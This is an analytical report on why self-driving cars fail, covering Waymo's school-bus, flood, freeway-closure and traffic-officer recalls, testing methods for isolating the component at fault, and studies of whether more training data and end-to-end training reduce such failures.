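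The conflict with the priority feature probably does not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations there between May and November 2025. Any that happened before the cars received the August software must have had another cause, because Waymo states that the behaviour appeared only with that release. CBS News reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 more violations by 5 December. The 26 violations are more than twice the number of citations that Waymo linked to the defect, although police do not cite every violation.

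Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA of five violations in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. A district official told CBS News of only one citation after the fix. The two accounts may be based on different dates for the fix, since Waymo updated its cars over 12 days and some could still have had the old software in the middle of the month.

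An incident on 12 January 2026 clearly came after the rollout and had a different mechanism. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the other side of the road. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

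A person gave the wrong answer, but the car's designers had let one remote answer overrule a stop the car had already made. If they had required the car to wait until the stop arm folded away, the mistake would have done no harm. The NTSB's account includes neither the order of priorities nor the new prediction method. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause and is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

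In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

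The later incidents do not prove that Waymo's fix failed. The fix may have completely removed one cause while others, such as wrong answers from remote staff, kept producing the same violation. NHTSA has left the question open. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency intends to identify the causes of the later incidents and judge the remedy.

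The December 2025 filing explains one defect well, but it does not show what share of the school-bus violations that defect caused. The filing alone was therefore not enough to infer the cause of all the violations.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

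NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reports that on faster roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that might be impassable. The perception system therefore detected the flooding, and the error was the decision to continue. That points to a design error if engineers wrote the rule for responding to water. But a trained planner could have made the same decision, and the perception system may have underestimated the depth.

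On the day of the accident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive in weather that might cause flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way can prevent another accident, but it does not help identify the cause, because it would work equally well whether the fault was a bad rule, a badly trained model or a sensor that cannot judge depth.

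### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone recalls began with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each, a Waymo vehicle failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better information about closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. Cones leave gaps wide enough for a car, so a planner that treats them only as objects to steer around can find a clear path between them. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could identify the root causes.

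In its first detailed account to NHTSA, sent in June, Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to its cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation suggests a design error. For example, a car might swerve into a closed lane to avoid a slow vehicle because its rules treated the vehicle as the greater danger. Failing to recognise the zone suggests a training data gap, particularly in Phoenix, where the cars missed the signs entirely.

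By the time Waymo amended the filing in July, it had updated its cars and returned to the freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended, describes new software that recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. As part of the remedy, Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ability to help. The amended report still joined the two explanations with "and/or" and left the space for the cause empty. Because the remedy covered both explanations, it does not show which one was right.

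Every Waymo capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Yet Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article about the new filings on AutoSpies, a site for car enthusiasts. None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the department cited three cars that had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame. Another Waymo had tried to get around a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways anywhere in the United States,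 and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086 for 4,488 vehicles.

The earlier fix evidently did not prevent these 11 entries. The counts alone do not show whether it made such entries rarer, because that depends on how many miles the cars drove on freeways in each period. The 13 entries in spring also happened on only three days. When several cars with the same software reach the same closure, one weakness can cause several entries within hours, so the number of entries depends more on how many cars passed by than on how many different situations the software could not handle.

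The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* quotes only "unusual circumstances" as an explanation for the autumn events. Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November. A remedy that mainly improves recognition would favour a training data gap as the cause, while a new rule for what to do at a row of cones would favour a design error.

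### An officer behind traffic

Waymo filed recall 26E087 on the same day. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, the Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

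The car recognized the signal correctly at first, but nothing in its software made it keep following the signal once the officer was out of view. Uber's software in Tempe similarly discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A rule to follow an instruction until someone cancels it would have kept the Waymo in place, so the most plausible cause is a design error. A trained model that uses only the last few seconds of data could fail in the same way, but an engineer would also have chosen that time limit.

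Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, so the complete fix came six months after the crash. By contrast, it had fixed the towed-truck problem across its fleet in about a month.

### What the recalls have in common

The following table covers Waymo's eight recalls and the Cruise recall over the bus.

| Event | Function that failed | Stated mechanism | Remedy | Most plausible cause |
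|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus (Cruise, 2023) | Prediction | Wrong prediction about the bus, so late braking | Software update | Undecided: training data gap or design error |
| Towed pickup (2023) | Prediction, perhaps after a perception error | Wrong prediction of the pickup's motion | Software update | Training data gap, though the filing does not decide |
| Utility pole (2024) | Perception and map | Low damage score and no hard road edge on the map | Software and map updates | Conventional software fault in the map; the cause of the low score is undecided |
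| Chains and gates (2022–2024) | Perception or planning | How the system detected the barrier or responded to it | Software update | Undecided |
| School buses (2025) | Planning, after a change in prediction | Avoiding blocking the bus took precedence over waiting | New order of priorities | Design error |
| Flooded road (2026) | Planning | Slowed for water but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy to follow | Design error, though the filing does not decide |
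| Freeway construction zones (spring 2026) | Perception, planning or both | Other hazards ranked too high "and/or" zone not recognised | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed | Undecided: training data gap, design error or both |
| Closed freeway lanes (autumn 2026) | Unclear | Entered closed lanes in "unusual circumstances" | No freeway driving until a fix is ready | Undecided |
| Manual traffic control (2026) | Planning | Moved off after losing sight of the officer | Software update | Design error, though a trained model is possible |

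Of the nine rows, a design error is the most plausible cause in three, a training data gap in one and a conventional software fault in one. The other four are undecided. Depending on their causes, training data gaps could outnumber design errors five to three or be outnumbered seven to one, so the recalls cannot show which is more common. Even the school-bus row, the most certain of the nine, relies on Waymo's own account.

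In every case that Waymo described in detail, the car kept driving and chose the wrong action. None of the stated causes involves a broken sensor, a late timestamp or a program that stopped running. These failures fit what safety standards call a functional insufficiency better than what they call a malfunction. The main exception is the substandard map.

The nine rows leave out some robotaxi recalls, including Cruise's recalls in 2022 and after the October 2023 pedestrian crash, and those by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Pony.ai's recall over a false alarm, which was clearly a conventional software fault, is also missing. Waymo accounts for eight of the nine rows, so the pattern may reflect how one company builds and tests its cars.

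### Faults that never lead to a recall

Recalls probably under-represent malfunctions that a car detects itself. If a program freezes, a watchdog can stop the car. The NTSB notes that a Level 4 system is expected to handle failures this way, by stopping safely without a human driver. Usually nobody gets hurt, the police have no reason to issue a citation, and engineers can fix the bug in the next routine release. A car that wrongly plans to pass a school bus does not trigger this safeguard, because every part of it is running normally.

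This can greatly distort the count. Suppose a fleet develops 100 conventional software faults and 100 functional insufficiencies in a year. If self-checks catch 95 of the faults but only 10 of the insufficiencies, 5 faults and 90 insufficiencies remain that can cause incidents on the road. Insufficiencies would then appear 18 times as common in the incident record, even though both started at 100. These numbers are invented, and no public source gives the real ones. But the direction of the bias is fairly certain as long as self-checks are better at detecting a frozen program than a bad decision.

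Pony.ai's fault reached the recall record only because the self-check itself led to a crash.

Recalls also overrepresent failures that outsiders can see. The bus in the January case had cameras that record drivers who ignore its stop arms, and NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of a media report. The investigation into chains and gates began with incident reports. Outsiders don't notice a timing fault that makes a car brake a little late but doesn't cause a collision.

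The legal threshold also leaves room for judgement. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA once it decides "in good faith" that a defect is related to safety, according to the statute quoted by NBC Washington. Before Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the school-bus software, it reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. A company could reasonably use such a comparison to judge how serious a defect is, but it could also conclude that a rare bug does not need a recall.

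Pressure from the regulator may influence that decision. Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo about the violations in Austin and asked whether the company had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall.

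## Can the cause of a single failure be isolated by testing?

A recall filing can leave the cause blank. An engineer with the car's recording and software can run the single-change test as an experiment, repeating the failure and changing one thing at a time. In a replay, the engineer recreates the events before the crash and lets the software drive through them. In a substitution, the engineer also replaces one component's output with the correct one. If the crash no longer happens, that component contributed to it.

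A recording alone is usually not enough for a full replay. If the corrected car brakes earlier than the real one did, every later recorded camera image shows the road from a place the car has not reached. Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator, which can generate new sensor data as the car leaves its original path. The simulator also has the exact position of every object, so it can supply the correct outputs. Engineers must first reproduce the crash in the simulator with the original software. If they can't, the simulation lacks something that mattered, such as glare or a late message.

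Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, automated substitution for Apollo. Their tool can supply ideal outputs for perception, prediction, localization and control. It has no ideal planner, because no known algorithm guarantees the best plan in the time available. Planning faults are therefore found by elimination:

1. Give the planner ideal inputs and make the car follow its path exactly. If the crash still happens, blame planning.
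2. If the crash disappears, clear planning and substitute the other components one at a time.
3. Search for the last moment at which a correct output would still have prevented the crash. Halving the interval each time, about ten reruns can search 1,000 outputs.

The tool identified the right component for all eight real bugs in the test, but seven of those bugs were in planning, so guessing "planning" every time would have been right for seven. Faults that the researchers inserted into all five components provide stronger evidence. The tool identified the faulty component every time and the exact faulty output in all but one case.

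That miss probably happened because two runs of the same scenario are never quite identical. Repeating the test helps. If the crash recurs in only 60 percent of reruns, one clean run after a substitution is weak evidence that the substitution prevented it. Four clean runs in a row would happen less than 3 percent of the time if the substitution had no effect.

### When either repair prevents the crash

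Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle. It takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 43 metres to stop. Its planner triggers a stop when the estimated distance falls to 45 metres. Low sun causes the perception system to overestimate the distance by 20 metres, but the system also gives the estimate a standard deviation of 12 metres.

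The planner ignores the uncertainty and decides to stop when the vehicle is actually 25 metres away. The car hits it at about 15 metres per second. The car would have stopped about 2 metres short if the planner had used the correct distance, and about 6 metres short if it had subtracted two standard deviations from the incorrect estimate.

| | Planner ignores uncertainty | Planner allows for uncertainty |
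|---|---|---|
| Distance 20 metres too long | Crash | Stops |
| Correct distance | Stops | Stops |

The crash needed both defects, so neither alone is the cause. An engineer who tries only one repair will blame whichever component they repaired. An engineer following Wan and colleagues' procedure would blame perception, because its first step is to give the planner ideal inputs, and with those the car stops.

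Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume only one component is faulty. They argue that if a bug appears less than once in 18,000 miles, two independent bugs will almost never coincide. But the planner in this example is always flawed, and the flaw matters only when the perception output is uncertain, so the chance of the two problems acting together is roughly the chance of bad glare.

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha found a crash like this in openpilot. They simulated a highway with five other vehicles and varied the weather and traffic. About one run in 10,000 ended in a crash or came within a tenth of a second of one, which they converted to one failure per 1,250 miles.

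In one of these crashes, openpilot tracked the car ahead well until direct sunlight blinded the camera. The perception output then correctly showed high uncertainty about the car's position, but the best estimate of that position had shifted well forward. The planner relied on that estimate without allowing enough for the uncertainty, so openpilot accelerated into the car.

Norden and colleagues concluded that neither the perception system nor the planner had failed catastrophically, and that testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. They recommended better vision in bad conditions and a more cautious planner, but did not test the two changes separately. Their simulator had no radar, which most cars running openpilot used, so some of these crashes might not happen on the road.

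In such a case, investigators can identify the first component that failed only if someone has specified what counts as a wrong output. If perception was required to report an accurate distance, it failed first, but if it was required to report a well-calibrated estimate of uncertainty, it met that requirement and the planner's rule was a design error.

### When one repair changes nothing

Two defects can also hide each other. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied substitution to individual steps inside perception. In one Apollo recording, the camera showed pedestrians who were missing from the final list of objects. Supplying the correct camera detections did not help, because the step that merges the sensors' results did not use them. The pedestrians appeared in the list only when the researchers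 corrected both steps.

Testing every combination is the safest approach, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Five components need 32 runs, and ten need 1,024. Wang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by using the known connections between steps to rule out whole branches at once. On real faults from Autoware, their method needed an average of three substitutions and about five minutes.

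Wang and colleagues' method identified 95 percent of the faulty steps in one complete explanation of each failure, compared with 56 percent for the older method from Wan and colleagues, which stops searching too early. With two inserted faults, the figures were 90 and 43 percent. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and the older method was designed to compare whole components, not steps within perception.

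The method was also tested on a real car, with a person at the scene supplying the correct answer. The car had missed a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. Correcting both the lidar network and a later step that checks its detections made the cone appear in the car's list of detected objects. Because this kind of test checks only whether an object reaches that list, it avoids the problem of the car leaving its recorded path.

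### Changing the scene and the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that replays an accident and looks for the smallest change to the scene that prevents it, such as moving or removing a vehicle. The tool then compares the software's internal messages in the two runs to find the module that first behaved differently. Finally, it searches that module's settings for a small change that prevents the accident in the original scene. With the new settings, the car must behave almost as before until shortly before the accident, so the tool cannot succeed by keeping it parked.

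In one case, a car running the research system LAV stopped unexpectedly in a roundabout. Removing a red truck from the scene prevented the stop. With the truck in view, a neural network for detecting red lights and hazards gave a braking probability of about 0.2, and a hand-written rule applied the brakes above 0.1. Raising that threshold also prevented the stop, but raising the speed limit did not.

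Feng and colleagues studied 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and found a setting responsible for ten of the types. The other two types, which accounted for seven accidents, involved missing features, such as the ability to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side. The driving software, Apollo, has 1,114 settings, and identifying the module at fault first cut the search by about 86 percent on average. Without that step, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

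ROCAS identifies the threshold as the cause of the stop in the roundabout, but the network had also partly mistaken a truck for a red light, which could be due to a learned shortcut or a training data gap. The tool can only identify settings as causes because it changes settings and not the network's weights.

In another case, LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, and the tool's remedy was to raise the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, a car might ignore a real red light unless the network was almost certain. Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and more trips succeeded. Because these tests were small variations on the same accidents, they are weak evidence that the car would still stop when it should.

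### Diagnosis from recordings alone

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that analyzes a recording of a failure instead of rerunning it. The tool cuts the recording down to the part relevant to the failure, then compares what the software predicted other vehicles would do with what they did. If the prediction was right, it checks the driving decision, then the planned speed, and finally whether the car followed the plan.

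One recording was cut from 17 seconds to 4. The car had overtaken a vehicle at a junction because it failed to predict another vehicle's path. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h with less than 14 metres to go.

ACAV found at least one contributing event in 103 of 110 simulated accidents.

| Event | Accidents |
|---|---|
| Vehicle out of control | 103 |
| Unsafe speed or path | 67 |
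| Wrong predicted path | 51 |
| Another vehicle wrongly given low priority | 26 |
| Wrong driving decision | 17 |

These add up to more than two events per accident, so the tool often leaves an engineer with several possible causes. Loss of control appears every time because all the accidents happened in simulated rain or snow, so it doesn't help distinguish one accident from another.

Sun and colleagues then inserted faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 more accident recordings. ACAV identified the right kind of event in 96 percent of the 281 accidents with prediction faults and 86 percent of the 925 with planning faults. They inserted no perception faults, and none of ACAV's five categories is a perception error. If the software detected a vehicle too late, ACAV would have to put the error in another category or miss it.

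In November 2026, Seegers and colleagues published a method for Volvo's driverless trucks that starts from a brief incident report and one recording. Ordinary programs pick out unusual signals, and several AI analysts independently propose causes. Only one analyst sees the theory of the person who reported the problem, so a wrong guess cannot mislead the others. The method ranks explanations higher when several analysts reach them.

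One truck stopped during a rollover test because its trailer was tilted too far. After a remote restart, it finished unloading at the same dangerous angle. The reporter suspected the choice of unloading spot. Three analysts who had not seen this theory traced the problem to the restart, which created a new safety check that reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished unloading before then.

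The method's top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 of 12 incidents, compared with 8 for a single AI agent. Its median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. In three incidents, the method pointed to a file or module that the developers had changed, but neither of the two engineers who reviewed the results accepted its explanation.

The method does not rerun anything to test its explanations, and it may not detect a cause that leaves nothing unusual in the recording, such as a missing message or possibly a wrong but plausible timestamp.

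### Telling a data gap from a bug

Even a perfect substitution test cannot show whether the fault was in the training data or the code. When a simulator supplies the correct list of objects, it bypasses the camera, its timestamps and calibration, the neural network, and the code that filters the network's results. If the crash no longer happens, the fault could have been in any of these.

One of the Autoware failures that Wang and colleagues analysed shows how hard it is to isolate a cause by testing. A lidar network failed to detect a truck, which suggests a training data gap. A separate branch of ordinary code should have caught the truck, but it grouped the laser points wrongly and its size limit for trucks was too low. Fixing either branch could have allowed the system to detect the truck. The developers raised the size limit, so anyone who inferred the cause from that repair would miss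 the network's failure.

In the second case, a car would not drive up a ramp because it treated the slope as an obstacle. This looked like a perception error, but supplying perfect object detections did not help. The planner was also receiving unfiltered laser points and treated those from the ramp's surface as an obstacle, so more training examples of ramps would not have helped either.

Separating these possibilities takes further tests, each of which changes a smaller part of the system.

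| Test | What a successful result suggests |
|---|---|
| Replay with the original message timing, then with controlled clocks and message order | Timing fault, if only the original timing causes the failure |
| Correct the timestamps and sensor alignment, then rerun the same model | Sensor interface fault |
| Run the same model on the recorded images outside the car's software | Conventional software fault in the surrounding code, if the model now gives the right answer |
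| Rerun the same model on clean input, such as the same scene without glare | Sensing limit, or too little training data for that condition |
| Add or remove a suspected cue, such as flashing police lights | Learned shortcut |
| Retrain with added examples and leave the code alone | Training data gap or learned shortcut |
| Change a hand-written rule and leave the model alone | Design error, if the old rule worked as specified |

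The first test matters because the usual way of making replays repeatable can remove the fault. openpilot stamped its messages with a real-time clock that did not match the simulator's, so Norden and colleagues supplied the simulator's clock instead and forced the control components to run in a fixed order. This made their results easier to reproduce, but it could also have prevented a crash caused by messages arriving in the wrong order.

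Engineers should test the sensors before retraining the network, because a network retrained on images from a misaligned camera may learn to compensate for the misalignment. The crash would not recur even though the camera was still misaligned, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that a lack of training data had caused it.

Retraining also needs a comparison. The engineers should train one set of models with the new examples and another with the same number of ordinary ones, using several random starting states in each set. Otherwise, the large differences that Codevilla and colleagues found between random starts could be mistaken for an effect of the new data. The test scenes should include overturned trailers that were not among the new examples, since a model can memorise the ones it has seen.

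If only the models trained with the new examples improve, the missing data probably contributed to the failure. If neither set of models improves, the new examples may still have been too few or too similar.

Real repairs seldom change one thing at a time. When Autoware kept missing traffic cones, its developers added artificial training examples for the camera detector, changed how the software matches camera and lidar results, and corrected a filter that was discarding cones. All three changes may have been sensible, but their combined success cannot show which were necessary.

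End-to-end networks allow fewer of these tests. Feng and colleagues note that with such a system, ROCAS can identify the object that triggered an accident but not the responsible module or setting. Engineers can still correct the timestamps, clean the input or retrain, because none of these requires an intermediate list of obstacles.

### What outsiders would need

An outsider running these tests would need the raw sensor data with capture and arrival times, the calibration files, the map, the settings and the messages between modules. They would also need the exact software version and the model's weights. The retraining test also requires either the training data or a company willing to run the test under supervision.

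Getting access to accident data is harder than storing it. Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents partly because companies usually treat real accident data as proprietary. In their tests, the messages from the last 30 seconds before a simulated accident took up about 30 megabytes. Raw sensor data are much larger, and a few minutes of driving produces gigabytes on Volvo's trucks, but a company could keep only the data from crashes.

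Public reports contain short descriptions instead of recordings. The CRASH study found that these descriptions are often too vague even to identify the failed component. None of the tests in the table is possible with a description alone.

Investigators can obtain more data, but even with the data from Uber's car, the NTSB did not establish why the labels kept changing. Running the recorded sensor data through the same model, and then through versions retrained on more examples of people pushing bicycles, could have narrowed down the cause.

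A company could also allow limited testing without handing over its code. Norden and colleagues designed their method to need only one number from each simulation, a measure of how close the car came to a crash. An outside tester could compare that number for the same scene with and without glare to learn whether the glare mattered, but could not tell whether the fault was in the network or in the code around it.

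## Do more data and end-to-end training remove these failures?

If missing training data caused most failures, a company could remove most of them by collecting more. Researchers at Waymo and the chipmaker NVIDIA each found that driving models keep getting better at predicting human driving as they train on more data, but that the gains shrink. Their results differ on whether the models also get better at controlling a simulated car.

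### Waymo's scaling study

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, cut into 541 million overlapping examples. In each example, a model received five seconds of history and predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users. They trained 84 models at seven levels of computation. The largest model had about 130 times as many parameters as the smallest.

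For each budget, they found the mix of model size and data that gave the lowest loss. These lowest losses followed the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where C is the computation spent on training, b is negative, and L∞ is a floor that extra computation does not lower. The best use of ten times the computation was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Model size and data therefore grew together, and the formula does not isolate the effect of data.

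Some of the floor may be real uncertainty, since no model can predict with certainty whether a driver who hasn't signalled is about to turn. But Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it comes mainly from the limited dataset, the overlap between examples, and the basic description of the scene that the models received. Better inputs could lower that part of the floor.

The researchers then gave each model a route and let it drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, making a new plan every tenth of a second. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computation grew, along a similar curve with its own lower limit.

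This is the best public evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction. But the failure count includes both collisions and poor progress, so a model could lower it just by hesitating less. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their compute budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a scaling law for simulated driving. Their models also received a list of objects, lanes and traffic lights instead of sensor data, so the study does not cover failures such as cameras missing a trailer or a lidar scan arriving late.

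### From camera images to a path

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested a network that turns camera images directly into a planned path. They trained it on ten datasets, from 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice the size of the one before. They measured how far the planned position after three seconds was from where the human driver had actually gone. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, the fitted curve was

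y = 0.543 + 1.358x⁻⁰·³⁹⁶

where x is the number of hours. At 8,192 hours, y is about 0.58. The floor of 0.543 is only about 7 percent lower, so by this fit no amount of similar data would improve the network by more than that.

Naumann and colleagues estimated that a further 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of data, 3 percent about 29,000, and 5 percent about 273,000. The error at 8,192 hours was 0.91 metres, so adding 273,000 hours would reduce it by less than 5 centimetres. These estimates may be too low, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the error that actually took 8,192.

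A large robotaxi company could easily collect this much data. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 273,000 hours is about 6.8 million miles, and Waymo drives millions of miles a week. Using a larger network helped more than adding driving data. The larger network matched the smaller network's best result with only about 3,000 hours of data.

The simulated driving results were worse. In two highway scenarios with little traffic, Naumann and colleagues measured how far the car drove before it left the drivable area. The distance grew until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 kilometre, even though the prediction error on the fitted curve still fell by about 16 percent between 256 and 8,192 hours. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes the same experiments as showing roughly steady gains in simulated driving too, which does not match what Naumann and colleagues reported.

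Making the training images look more like the simulator's did not help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path. Naumann and colleagues partly blame compounding errors. They recommend training on recoveries from near-failures, or training the model while it drives in simulation.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a result between those of the other two studies. When tested on unseen scenes in a simulator, its planners trained by imitation improved with more training data up to about 20,000 scenes, then levelled off. The three studies used different models, inputs and simulators, so the point at which more data stops helping probably depends on the setup. For example, Waymo's models had an advantage over NVIDIA's because they received object positions and did not have to interpret simulated images.

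### Average error and rare events

None of these studies reports a separate error for anything as rare as an overturned trailer. Naumann and colleagues come closest by splitting the NVIDIA data by manoeuvre. Lane keeping made up 91.8 percent of the data, turns 5.2 percent and lane changes 3 percent. With 8,192 hours of data, the error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. Lane keeping also improved the most from the smallest dataset to the largest.

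Lane changes and turns are everyday manoeuvres, and the average already says little about them. It says even less about overturned trailers.

A more direct test is to add rare examples deliberately. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Zheng and colleagues trained end-to-end models on 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 kinds of scenario. Increasing the share of rare scenarios improved performance significantly. The driver-assistance company Mobileye also argues for this approach in *Diagnosing the Long Tail*, which describes how the company turns unusual cases into targeted training. However, engineers can only add the kinds of event they know to look for.

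Recordings of other road users are another possible source of rare examples. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of other road users' driving improved a model about as much as two or three miles of driving by Waymo's own staff. Other drivers make mistakes that trained safety drivers avoid, so these recordings may contain more unusual events. But the researchers measured only average loss, not performance on rare events, and a planner that imitates the recordings could also copy the mistakes.

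### What end-to-end training removes

In the older design, engineers decide which facts perception passes to planning. End-to-end training instead uses errors in the final path to adjust the weights of the whole network, including the layers that process the sensor data, so perception can learn to keep the information planning needs.

End-to-end training can remove some of the faults in the earlier examples. A network trained as a whole has no hand-written connection like the one in Autoware that ignored the car's size, and it doesn't need a fixed list of goals like Uber's.

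Waymo trains its driving model end to end but keeps some of the older structure. The company said in December 2025 that the model passes learned numerical descriptions between its components and also produces explicit objects, attributes and road layouts, which other software can check. An earlier Waymo prototype, EMMA, mapped camera data directly to driving outputs. Waymo's researchers found that EMMA reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computation for real-world use, according to Understanding AI.

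Any design still needs a lot of ordinary engineering, from timestamping sensor data to recognising when the car is outside its operational design domain. Even NVIDIA's simple end-to-end model needed a rule-based controller to follow its path in simulation. A network might learn to compensate for a camera that always points half a degree to the left, but not for one knocked out of alignment after training.

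Hand-written code also helps create the training data. Naumann and colleagues used software to work out from maps when a driver was turning or changing lanes, and to fill in missing connections between lanes. They checked the labels and found few problems. A bug in such code would give the network wrong examples, as happened when openpilot's labelling software classified reflections as lane markings.

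The most important hand-designed part of Waymo's system is a validation layer that checks every path the main model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as a separate, AI-based system that tests paths against physics and traffic laws. The layer can reject a path that would hit a detected pedestrian even if the planner has learned a bad shortcut.

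The layer's independence matters most when the first error is in perception. According to the 2025 description, the component that generates the car's path also generates signals for checking it. If both the path and the check depend on perception output that missed a trailer, the check will pass a path that runs into the trailer.

### The developers' case

The developers differ on what they expect to solve rare situations. Waymo relies on large models, simulation and its own driverless experience. It uses a vision-language model to interpret scenes far outside its normal training data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, and the model can suggest another route. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning to drive on their own.

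Raquel Urtasun, the founder of the self-driving company Waabi, rejects both writing rules by hand and collecting billions of miles of driving data. In Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026), she argues that a few people cannot write rules for everything a car must do. Waabi trains its system in a simulator and aims for it to learn from few examples and transfer between trucks and cars. Waabi's trucks still had safety drivers in September 2026, so the company has not yet shown how this approach performs without them.

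Waymo's most persuasive evidence is its crash record. In *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026), David Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says Waymo's vehicles were in crashes 68 percent less often than human drivers. The comparison covers all human drivers, including reckless ones, and many safety experts would prefer a stricter standard. It also measures the combined effect of Waymo's models, sensors, maps, safety checks, remote staff and choice of roads. The result therefore shows that the whole system can perform well, but not how much of that performance came from more training data.

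To find rare failures sooner, Waymo uses an automated "critic" that flags poor driving on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo then creates better versions of the flagged behaviour, retrains the driving software on them and tests the result. But the driving software, the simulator and the critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they can share its gaps. If that model's training data contained no overturned trailers, the simulator might rarely produce one, and the critic might not flag it when the software handles one badly. Real-world driving offers some protection, because passengers and local communities also report problems.

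### Koopman: too many kinds of rare event

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that developers can find and address enough rare events for cars to manage without human help. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that many of these events are unusual combinations of ordinary things. Even 20 yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations. A detector that recognises people, poles and signs can still confuse a person touching a fixed stop sign with a worker holding one on a loose pole. The first may be about to cross, while the second wants the car to wait until the sign turns.

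How much more driving data helps depends on how many kinds of events the risk is spread across. Suppose a car meets something it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles, and engineers permanently fix each kind of event after it first appears. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, a fleet will have seen more than 99 percent of them after 50 million miles, and new ones will appear only once every 1.5 million miles. If there are a million equally common kinds, the fleet will have seen only about 0.5 percent of them after the same distance, and new ones will appear almost as often as at the start. Koopman expects something closer to the second case, but nobody has published the data needed to settle the question.

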